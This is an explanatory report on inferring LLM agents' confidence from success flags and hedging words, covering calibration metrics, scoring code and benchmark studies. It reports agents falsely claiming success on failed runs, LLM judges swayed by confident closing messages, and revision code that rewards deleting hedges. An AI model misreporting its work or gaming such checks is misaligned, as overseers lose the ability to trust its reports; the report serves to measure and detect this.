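# Inferring an LLM agent's confidence from success flags and hedging words

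## What is an agent's confidence, and how is an estimate of it judged?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Agents book travel, edit code and answer customers. They fail often enough that the people who rely on them want to know how likely it is that each finished job is correct. In this report, an agent's confidence means that probability. Many agents never state it, so evaluators and developers estimate it from evidence such as a flag that reads "done", a "perhaps" in the closing message, or the text the model wrote while it worked. The tools for judging such estimates are older than language models; the Brier score, for example, dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

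### One task, from request to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy. The agent has tools for looking things up and for changing bookings, and a second language model plays the customer. Suppose the customer asks to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

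A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the single end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and it checks whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The outcome label, written $Y$ below, is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

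Outcome labels are also imperfect. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can earn a 1 while breaking the rules, for instance when the agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. A correct run can also be marked as a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they kept only the other 26. The agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better on the remaining tasks, as one would expect, since an agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. What counts as success also depends partly on which checks the benchmark's designers choose. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to the airline benchmark, list five kinds of check, from the state of the database to whether the agent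 made particular tool calls, and each task uses some subset of them.

### Confidence as a probability

A confidence score is a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that someone offers as the probability that a run succeeded, given what they have observed of it:

$$c \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the observed history. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the whole trajectory. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the history up to the current step, so that the score can steer a run still under way. Many earlier methods used much less, typically assessing only the final action, according to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026).

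The right score depends on $h$. When Yao and colleagues tested gpt-4o in 2024, it completed about 35% of the airline tasks, so 0.35 would have been a fair score for a random run that the observer had not seen. An observer who then sees the booking tool return an error, and sees that the agent doesn't try again, should give a lower score. A finished run has either succeeded or failed, and the probability describes how often runs that look like this one succeed.

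The score also belongs to the whole run rather than to its separate steps, and multiplying the step scores can give the wrong score for the run even when each step score is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, in which a task has two steps that must both succeed and one toss of a fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each has a 0.5 chance of success, so a score of 0.5 for each is correct. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step scores are still correct and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

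Often an agent's confidence score is missing because nobody asked for it. Standard benchmarks report only how many tasks an agent completed. To get confidence scores, Rabanser and colleagues had to add a step in which they asked each agent, after each run, to rate its own work from 0 to 100. When they could not parse the reply, they used a score computed from the number of errors during the run. Confidence is harder to recover from old logs. A current model can be given a stored transcript and asked for a probability, but the answer is the confidence of the model reading the transcript, which may not be the model that did the work.

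Providers may also withhold the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Rabanser and colleagues write that API access to models like GPT-4 or Claude does not expose them, which looks too sweeping, at least for OpenAI. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports getting them from gpt-5.4 but not from gpt-5.4-mini, even with reasoning switched off. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user claims that OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned them since o1-preview. These are users' reports, not documentation, but anyone planning to rely on token probabilities should first test the exact model and settings.

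A user can use a confidence score to decide whether to accept a result, check it, or pass the task to a person. During a run, the score can also determine whether the agent continues. Scores also help compare agents. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of airline requests. If one gives low scores to the requests it fails, staff can take those over. If the other's scores don't distinguish its failures from its successes, that agent is much less useful.

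### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if runs scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, and likewise at every other value. In symbols, $P(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$. Discrimination is a score's ability to rank successful runs above failed ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ runs into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score $\bar c_b$ in each bin with the success rate $\bar y_b$ there:

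$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of runs in bin $b$. Zero is best.

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one successful run and one failed run at random, and AUROC is the chance that the successful one has the higher score. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the metrics in its agent reliability framework, counts ties as half:

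$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{\text{success}} \times n_{\text{failure}}}$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank runs in reverse order.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and label, so lower is better (Princeton University reports one minus this figure, which turns the scale around):

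$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected value of one term of the Brier score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is smallest at $c = p$. Reporting a confidence above or below $p$ therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper.

Accuracy at a given coverage is the measure closest to how a user applies a confidence score. It is the success rate among the highest-scoring runs, where coverage is the share of runs kept. At 100% coverage, it equals the agent's overall success rate. If the score is useful, the success rate rises as coverage shrinks. The risk–coverage curve plots the failure rate among the kept runs against coverage.

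Ten runs are enough to see these measures disagree. Say six succeed and four fail, and three people score the same ten runs.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Success rate at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.6 for every run | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 60% on average |
| Inflated: 0.97 for each success, 0.92 for each failure | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Two-level: 0.8 for five runs, of which four succeed; 0.4 for five, of which two succeed | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 80% |

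The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since runs scored 0.6 succeed 60% of the time. But it can't help choose which runs to trust, because every run gets the same score. The inflated score separates successes from failures perfectly, but it is badly calibrated, and its Brier score is worse than the constant score's.

Inaccurate confidence values cost money when someone takes them literally. Suppose a failed booking change costs $200 to fix, and a staff check costs $20 and always catches the failure in time. Checking pays when the chance of failure is above 10%, so the airline checks every run scored below 0.9. The inflated score puts no run below 0.9, so the airline checks none of them and the four failures cost $800. Checking all ten runs would have cost $200. The ranking is still valuable, because a manager who knew from past runs to set the threshold at 0.95 would check only the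 four failures and spend $80.

The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a decomposition due to Murphy (1973) pulls them apart. Group the runs by their score $v$, and write $\bar y_v$ for the success rate in each group and $\bar y$ for the overall rate:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}(v-\bar y_v)^2 \;-\; \sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}(\bar y_v-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second lowers the total when a score sorts runs into groups with different success rates. The last term depends only on how often the agent succeeds, so it is 0.24 for every score in the example. Both sums are zero for the constant score, so its total stays at 0.24. The second sum lowers the two-level score's total by 0.04. For the inflated score, the second sum gives the largest possible reduction, 0.24, but miscalibration adds 0.34.

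Scores very close to the constant score occur in real data. Mammen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small coding model, on 200 Bash command-line tasks, and it succeeded on 22.5% of them. They built a confidence score from its token probabilities and adjusted it to match observed success. The adjusted score had an ECE of 0.006, by far the lowest of the four methods they compared, but an AUROC of 0.482. Its Brier score was 0.175, and giving every run a confidence of 0.225 would have scored 0.174. The method of Zhang, Xiong and Wu, which uses the token probabilities across the whole trajectory, had a much worse ECE of 0.075 but an AUROC of 0.698. Choosing the method with the lowest ECE would therefore have meant choosing one that did not separate successful runs from failed ones.

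Newer models don't always improve on both properties. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated on both of their benchmarks, but discrimination mostly got worse on GAIA, a set of research-style questions that require web browsing and file handling.

ECE depends on where the bins fall. With ten equal bins, both values of the inflated score, 0.92 and 0.97, fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.35, but with bins narrow enough to separate them it is 0.39. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best.

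A confidence score can have a high AUROC because it tracks something simple, such as output length or task difficulty. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence at every step in two text games and a simulated web shop, and those statements reached AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained confidence in both games. A score that is high on easy tasks and low on hard ones will also rank runs well across a benchmark, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Hathidara therefore also computes AUROC within single tasks, which removes difficulty from the comparison. Knowing which tasks are hard may be enough for an airline deciding which kinds of request to automate, but not for deciding whether a particular rebooking went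 through.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

People use "confidence" for three different quantities. The first is a model's internal confidence, which often means some summary of the probabilities it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. The second is the confidence readers find in the agent's text, either in its wording ("your flight is now changed" versus "I think that worked") or in a percentage it states. The third is the run's actual chance of success, and measuring it requires outcome labels.

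Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, as Lin and colleagues note, but the model splits its probability between them, so its confidence in the answer can look low when only the phrasing is uncertain. The opposite error, a high probability for a false statement, is worse for agents. In a customer service chat, "Your reservation has been updated" may be a very predictable sentence whether or not the database has changed. Mammen and colleagues tested token probabilities on three models and three kinds of coding task, and the AUROC was below 0.56 in six of the nine combinations.

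Training can change whether a model's internal or stated confidence better predicts success. Before Hathidara's training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. Afterwards, stated confidence was the better predictor. In the web shop, it reached an AUROC of 0.850, while the token-based signal fell to 0.430, which is worse than guessing. Training had made the model's word choices far more predictable, most of all on steps in failing runs.

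A text can sound confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Nothing in the reply gave him a reason to doubt it, but the airline's policy did not allow such claims, and a tribunal ordered the company to pay damages.

A count of hedging words measures how confident a text sounds. Using that count as a confidence score requires showing that runs with more hedging words in their messages fail more often, and by how much.

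## How is a score built from a success flag and hedging words?

A developer can turn an agent's last message into a number by starting from whether the agent reported success and taking something off for each word of doubt. Let $f$ be 1 if the agent reports success and 0 if it reports failure, and let $k$ be the number of hedging words in the message. One such rule is

$$c = \max(0,\; b_f - 0.1\,k), \qquad b_1 = 0.9, \quad b_0 = 0.3$$

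This rule is a constructed example, and its constants come from no published system. Published software uses similar ingredients in other combinations.

### From the last message to a number

Suppose an airline agent ends a run with "Your flight is changed. It seems the new ticket is on its way, but perhaps check your email tonight." A program would score it in five steps.

1. Read the flag. The agent reports success, so $f = 1$.
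2. Assign the base value, 0.9.
3. Match the message against a list of hedging words. If the list contains "seems" and "perhaps", $k = 2$.
4. Subtract 0.1 for each match, which leaves 0.7.
5. Clip the result so that it stays between 0 and 1. Here 0.7 needs no clipping.

Reading the flag is easy if the agent has to fill in a status field at the end of each run. Otherwise a person or a program has to decide from the agent's final message whether it is claiming success, and they can misjudge it. In the basic economy case, a correct agent ends with something like "I can't change this flight." A crude reader would record a failure, although the run may have succeeded.

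The software around the agent can also set the flag, but the flag then usually means only that the run ended without crashing or reaching a limit. An external grader's verdict isn't useful as an input because it is the outcome label that the score is supposed to predict.

Each base value implies a success rate for runs without hedging words. A base of 0.9 for reported successes means that 90% of them really succeed, and a base of 0.3 for reported failures means that 30% of them are in fact successes. The penalty determines how many hedging words cancel out the difference between a reported success and a reported failure. The bases are 0.6 apart, so with a penalty of 0.1 per word, a reported success with six hedging words gets the same score as a reported failure with none.

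Clipping matters mostly at the bottom of the scale. A reported failure scores 0 whether it contains three hedging words or ten. Taken literally, a score of 0 means that the run cannot have succeeded, and a word count is not enough evidence for that.

### Constants in published code

The closest published implementation comes from Brainwires, a software framework for building agents. Version 0.11.0 of its core library computes a weighted average of four parts.

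| Part | Weight | How the code sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | 0.30 | 0.95 if the model finished normally, 0.90 if it stopped to call a tool, 0.50 if it ran out of space, 0.30 if a content filter intervened |
| Wording | 0.35 | Starts at 0.75; minus 0.08 per hedging phrase (at most 0.35), minus 0.15 per self-correction (at most 0.30), plus 0.05 per confident phrase (at most 0.15); clipped to 0.25–0.98 |
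| Length | 0.15 | 0.90 for about 50 to 500 tokens, less for shorter or longer text |
| Structure | 0.20 | 0.70 for plain text, 0.90 if the response includes a tool call |

The stop reason is a code that indicates why the model stopped writing. A model that finishes its response gets the full 0.95 whether it falsely claims to have made a booking or truthfully reports that it failed.

Hedging has little effect on the total. One hedging phrase lowers the wording part by 0.08 and the overall score by $0.35 \times 0.08 = 0.028$. Because of the cap, hedging can lower the overall score by at most about 0.12, slightly less than the 0.135 deduction for a cut-off message.

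The library labels a response low-confidence if it scores below 0.6. Its test suite includes the sentence "I'm not sure, but I think maybe this could possibly work. Let me reconsider..." By the constants above, this scores 0.61 and counts as medium, but the test passes because it only requires a score below 0.75. A comment beside the test mentions five or more hedging patterns, but the sentence contains only four of the listed phrases. A plain-text message that finishes normally and has between 40 and about 8,000 characters can't score below 0.60, however much doubt it expresses, so a developer who wanted to send "low" responses to a person for checking would almost never have any to send.

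A comment at the top of the code cites *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) as the basis of the method. But the paper extracts confidence in three other ways. It uses the probability the model assigns to its response, adjusted for length, asks the model to rate its own answer, or asks for a 0 or a 1 and takes the probability the model gives to the 1. None of these methods counts hedging words, so the paper's results don't support the word list or its penalties.

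ruvllm's *Confidence-Based Revision (If-or-Else Pattern)* has no success flag at all. This code decides whether an agent should revise its output, and it does so when a score made of five parts falls below 0.7. One part, with a weight of 0.20, depends on eight phrases, among them "possibly", "might be" and the programmers' markers TODO and FIXME. No matches give that part a value of 1.0, and each match lowers it by 0.2 until it reaches 0.2 at four or more. A single "possibly" therefore costs 0.04 overall.

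The code's response to a hedging phrase is more worrying than the size of the penalty. It can write a revision request suggesting that the model "remove or clarify" the uncertain statement. The model can satisfy that request by just deleting "possibly", which raises the score without improving the work and removes a warning to the reader.

A third function, talk_box's *estimate_confidence()*, scores text by its hedging, assertiveness, length and structure. Its documentation gives example scores but not the constants behind them. "The answer is 42." scores about 0.75, and "I'm not sure, but maybe it's 42?" scores about 0.35. Both replies give the same answer, so the 0.40 difference is useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

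### How word lists are made and matched

Someone has to choose the words. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, compiled their lists by hand. They ran 7,500 simulated discussions in which groups of language models agreed on short thematic labels for online comments, and they wanted to track how assertive the models sounded from round to round. One list has 65 expressions of certainty, such as "definitely", "must" and "no doubt". The other has 70 hedging expressions, such as "might", "seems" and "from what I gather". For an utterance $u$ with $C$ matches on the certainty list and $H$ on the hedging list, the score is

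$$\text{Conf}(u) = \frac{C - H}{\text{tokens}(u)}$$

A 40-token message with two hedging expressions and no expressions of certainty scores −0.05. This is not a probability, and the paper describes the measure as capturing how assertive the language reads, not true certainty. Turning the score into a confidence estimate would require mapping −0.05 to a success rate.

Dividing by length keeps long messages from being penalized merely for having more words. But it also gives too little weight to important admissions in an agent's long reports. If an agent admits that the booking tool returned an error, the admission is just as important in a 200-word report as in a 20-word one, but the formula gives it a tenth of the weight in the longer report.

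The score also depends on which text is checked for hedging words. Parfenova and colleagues left DeepSeek's reasoning in its outputs and found that DeepSeek was the model most prone to hedging. They suggest that the reasoning text may explain part of this result. A rule meant for final messages should therefore be applied only to final messages, so that it doesn't compare one agent's reasoning with another's final summary.

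A shorter list with fuller matching rules comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, who studied how models explain their verdicts on personal disputes posted to Reddit. Their hedging list has twelve entries:

- seem\*, appear\*
- might, could, may
- perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely
- unclear, uncertain

The asterisk allows any ending, so "seem\*" also matches "seems" and "seemingly". Seven words, including "clearly" and "definitely", count as signs of confidence. The score is the number of confident words minus the number of hedging words, per 100 words of text. Explanations shorter than 20 words are excluded because a single match would change their scores too much.

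"Reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" seemed like plausible hedges but were dropped from the list because none of 200 randomly chosen occurrences in real text expressed doubt. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest attributed the quality to a feeling or an action. A developer could do the same check on a few hundred agent messages in an afternoon.

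Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also match whole words only, so "may" doesn't match inside "maybe". Brainwires and ruvllm search for strings of letters anywhere in the text, so both count "impossibly" as "possibly". Brainwires also finds "definitely" inside "indefinitely", so "your refund is on hold indefinitely" earns a bonus for confidence. ruvllm ignores case in this check, so it counts "todo" in "The todo app is finished" as a sign of doubt. Both packages count a phrase once, however often it occurs.

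Negation needs its own rule, since "not clearly" hardly expresses confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a match if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. They don't reverse the match, so "not clearly" counts as neutral. The rule can also discard real hedges. In "The change did not go through, perhaps because the card expired", "not" is three words before "perhaps", so "perhaps" isn't counted. Brainwires doesn't check for negation.

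Two constructed messages show how much depends on the list.

| Final message | Matches on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's hedging list | Matches on Brainwires' hedging list |
|---|---|---|
| "I've changed your flight to 14 May. It may take an hour to appear in the app. You could also call us to check." | 4 (May, may, appear, could) | 0 |
| "The booking tool returned an error after I submitted the request, so I'm not sure that your flight to Denver was changed." | 0 | 1 (I'm not sure) |

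Suppose both agents also set their status field to "done". With the first list, the 0.9 and 0.1 rule gives the routine confirmation 0.5 and the message about the error 0.9. With the second list, the confirmation gets 0.9 and the error message 0.8. The first list counts the month of May as a hedge, because matching ignores capital letters, and it doesn't include "not sure". This isn't a criticism of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's original study, which used the list on moral verdicts, where flight dates are rare. They warn that the method treats a word the same way in every context, only partly catches phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", and may not transfer to other subjects.

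A score can record whether any hedging words appear instead of counting them. The *Hedge* feature in conversational-featurizer is 1 if an utterance contains any listed phrase and 0 otherwise. Its documentation calls this approach naive, but it prevents one cautious paragraph from being penalized repeatedly.

### Eight runs

In this constructed example, four runs succeed and four fail. Agents report success in all four successful runs and in two of the failed ones.

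| Run | Outcome | Agent reports | Hedging words | Score from the flag alone | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Success | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Success | Success | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | Success | Success | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| D | Success | Success | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| E | Failure | Success | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F | Failure | Success | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| G | Failure | Failure | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
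| H | Failure | Failure | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The flag alone has an AUROC of 0.75, and the penalty lowers it to 0.69. Pairing each successful run with each failed one gives 16 pairs. Eight of them involve G or H, and both scores rank all eight correctly. The other eight pair a successful run with E or F, where the agent wrongly reported success. The flag can't separate these runs, so each pair counts as half a point, for a total of four.

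The penalty breaks most of those ties, but more of them wrongly than correctly. A and B now rank above F and tie with E, which earns three points. C and D, the hedged but correct runs, drop below both E and F and earn no points against them. The total falls from 12 points out of 16 to 11.

The Brier score rises only from 0.230 to 0.231. Lower scores for C and D increase the squared error because those runs succeeded, but lower scores for F and H reduce it by almost the same amount. Someone who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that the penalty makes no difference.

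If the airline accepts every run scored above 0.85, it accepts six runs using the flag alone, and four of them are correct. With the penalty, it accepts three, and two are correct. Two thirds of the accepted runs are correct either way, but the penalty leaves staff with five runs to check instead of two.

A yes-or-no version of the penalty, which subtracts 0.1 once if there is any hedging, has an AUROC of 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.21 on these runs. These scores are no reason to prefer it, because the eight runs were invented to illustrate a mechanism and aren't evidence about real agents. If C and D swapped hedging counts with E and F, the original penalty would rank all eight runs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The penalty helps if hedging is more common in false successes than in true ones, and hurts if it is less common.

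### What the constants assume

A fixed subtraction treats every hedging word as a separate piece of evidence. Even if that were right, subtraction would be the wrong arithmetic. When pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, and all equally strong, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of success by the same factor $r$ for each one:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = A_f \, r^{k}$$

Here $A_f$ is the odds of success for flag $f$ with no hedging words. Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the odds from 9 to 4, which multiplies them by 0.44. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the odds from 1.5 to 1, which multiplies them by 0.67. The rule therefore treats a hedging word as weaker evidence in the middle of the scale than near the top, and the only reason is that subtraction is convenient. If each word instead multiplied the odds by 0.44, run D would score 0.44 rather than 0.6.

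Hedging words aren't independent of each other. "I'm not sure, but it seems the change might not have saved" expresses one doubt, but a long enough word list will match three hedges in it. An agent that sees an error may also both report failure and write cautiously, and the rule then lowers the score twice for the same error. Brainwires' cap on the hedging penalty limits double counting among the hedging words, though the cap of 0.35 is as arbitrary as the 0.08.

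The score also assumes that all hedges should count equally. It subtracts 0.1 for "Perhaps bring a jacket", the same as for "I'm not sure the booking saved", though only the second is about whether the task succeeded. Brainwires subtracts more for self-corrections, such as "I made a mistake", than for hedges. But an agent that admits a mistake may also have fixed it, in which case the score falls when it should rise.

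The rule also assumes that a word means the same thing for every agent and task. Parfenova and colleagues found consistent differences in tone between models, with Mistral the most assertive, and every model became more assertive as the discussions went on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models hedged less when the same dispute was written in the third person instead of the first. Using a single penalty would treat these differences in style as differences in confidence. If a developer replaced one model with another, the average score could rise by 0.1 just because the new model writes one fewer "perhaps" per message.

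## How much does an agent's report of success tell us?

The scoring rule in the previous section starts at 0.9 for a reported success, which assumes that nine in ten such reports are true. The actual fraction depends heavily on the share of failed runs that also end in a report of success, which ranges from 3% to over 75% in the studies below.

### Three kinds of success flag

A log field called "success" can mean several things, and its name rarely makes clear which. It may be the agent's own claim, as when the agent sets its status to "done". It may be a technical signal from the surrounding software, such as the run ending without a crash or no tool returning an error. Or it may be an external grade based on comparing the result with the goal, as when the airline benchmark checks the final database.

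A run can achieve nothing even when all its technical signals look good. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents to copy a file to a second storage site and confirm that it had arrived. In 23 of the 56 runs where the storage service was working normally, the complete file wasn't there by the 30-second deadline. Some models had given the site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and its health indicators stayed green, but nothing changed at the site.

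Passing tests are stronger evidence, but only about what the tests cover. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents and test their drafts on two sample cases. Some of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples by the end of development, but those same agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases drawn from the same written requirements.

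Valid output is even weaker evidence. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) counts a research sub-task as completed if the agent produces valid results for it. Its GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of sub-tasks but improved on the existing methods it was trying to beat in only one of 15 runs.

### Why an external grade can't double as confidence

The external grade is usually the best evidence of success, but using it as a confidence score would only copy the outcome label $Y$ that the score has to predict. Setting $c = Y$ gives an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0, but these results give the evaluator no information. The grade also can't help a user who has to decide whether to trust a booking change before anyone has graded it.

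Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose a developer averages a "success" field from the logs with a wording score $w$, without realizing that the benchmark's grader filled in the field:

$$c = 0.5\,Y + 0.5\,w$$

If the wording score $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1, every success still scores above 0.5 and every failure below it, so the AUROC is 1. The expected Brier score is 0.083, compared with 0.24 for a constant score of 0.6 when the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The developer could easily conclude from these results that the random wording score works.

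Orzechowski and colleagues compare four common ways of deciding whether to accept a run as done: believe the agent, look for failed calls and alarms, have a language model read the transcript, or read the state of the service once when the agent reports. They judge all four against repeated readings of the service up to the deadline. These readings define the right answer, so they match it in every run. Orzechowski and colleagues rightly treat them as the reference and don't credit them with perfect accuracy.

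A check during the run can still be legitimate evidence. For example, software can look up a booking after the agent changes it, and a confidence score can use the result, as long as the outcome label comes from a separate, fuller check. The lookup will sometimes be wrong, and an evaluator can measure how often by comparing it with the label.

### False success in 9,876 customer-service runs

A false success is a failed run that the agent reports as completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common false successes are in 9,876 runs from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard. In these runs, eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, handled airline, retail and telecom requests. By the benchmark's grading, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

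Advani sorted the failed runs with a program that searched each agent's closing message for claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and for admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". The program labeled a run a false success if the message contained only completion phrases, an honest failure if it contained only admissions or handovers, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

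| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Advani elsewhere gives the retail figure as 48%.

These phrase lists are crude, and would count "It has been a pleasure helping you" as a claim of completion. Advani therefore had human annotators label 200 of the failed runs, 100 that the program had labeled false successes and 100 that it had labeled honest failures, before they saw the program's labels. Their labels matched the program's in 91.5% of cases (92 of the false successes and 91 of the honest failures), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In 11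 of the 17 disagreements, the annotators thought the message was ambiguous. The sample left out the runs that the program had called ambiguous, so we don't know how many of those messages a customer would have taken as a claim of success.

The share of failures that are false successes varies as much between models as between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

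The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can also act, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can change anything. For example, the customer may follow the agent's instructions to repair a broken data connection, one of the problems listed in Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*. A customer whose phone still has no data can say so before the agent signs off. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since the data include just one such domain, with 15 false successes. The phrase lists may also lower the rate. They look for finished bookings and refunds, so a false "Your internet should work now" would match neither list and count as ambiguous.

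### What a "done" is worth

Let $p$ be the share of runs that succeed and $q$ the share of failed runs that the agent reports as done. If the agent reports every success, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{done}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and all 60 end in "done". If 45% of the 40 failures also end in "done", 60 of the 78 reports are true, so "done" is right 77% of the time. If only 3% of the failures do, 60 of about 61 reports are true, so "done" is right 98% of the time. A fixed base value of 0.9 is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

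The error costs money whether staff trust the reports too much or too little. In the airline example from the first section, a failed change costs $200 to fix and a staff check costs $20. If 18 of the 78 reports are false, checking none of them costs $3,600 and checking all of them costs $1,560. If the false-report rate is 3%, checking none costs about $240 and checking all costs about $1,220. At a score of 0.9, checking and not checking cost the same on average, so the score gives staff no reason to prefer either.

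The success rate matters too.

| Share of runs that succeed | "Done" is right if 3% of failures are reported as done | If 45% are | If 76% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 49% | 36% |
| 60% | 98% | 77% | 66% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 84% |

A base of 0.9 fits only one cell of this table, which is close to the airline and retail runs that Advani studied. Agents in those runs succeeded about 78% of the time, so a report of "done" would have been right in 88% or 89% of cases. For telecom, the figure would be above 99%. A developer who tuned the base on the airline runs would find that 0.9 worked well, but it would stop working with harder requests or a model more prone to false success.

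Both headline figures depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked within the study. If every ambiguous message were a claim of success, the share of failures reported as done would be 62% for airline and 21% for telecom. With 60% of runs succeeding, a report of "done" would then be correct 71% of the time for airline and 88% for telecom. The flag can also miss real successes, since a crude reader logs a correct refusal as a failure. If that happened in 10% of successful runs, the 77% figure would fall to 75%.

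The agent's success rate does not affect how well a "done" flag ranks successes above failures. If the agent reports every success as done, along with a fraction $q$ of its failures, each success ties with those failures and ranks above the rest, so the AUROC is $1 - q/2$. This is 0.78 when the agent reports 45% of its failures as done and 0.99 when it reports 3%.

In Advani's second set of runs, agents report the outcome with a real flag instead of a phrase. The runs use AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database and separate tests grade the result. The models are old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Under two of the four agent designs, 2,014 runs ended with "success", but 1,425 of those had failed. A "success" was right only 29% of the time, and the flag's AUROC was 0.62.

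Agents with the other two designs reported "success" 2,602 times and never reported "fail". Many of their runs stopped without a report. Among the runs that did report, the flag never varies, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Before using a flag, a developer should check whether the agent ever sets it to anything other than "success".

### What LLM judges missed

A common remedy is to have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five different prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at separating false successes from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, didn't help, as the best AUROC was then 0.63. Newer models may do better.

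The agent's wording seems to have misled the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 when it could read the whole transcript and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Judges also consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although both kinds of run had failed. In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident reports of completion and left the rest of the run unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

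One of Advani's comparisons makes the judges look worse than they were. When each method flagged 10% of runs for review, the best judge caught 13% of false successes and a simple word-based classifier caught 72%. But the published precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs the judge scored were false successes, compared with about 7% of those the classifier scored. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier's was still higher, at 0.83.

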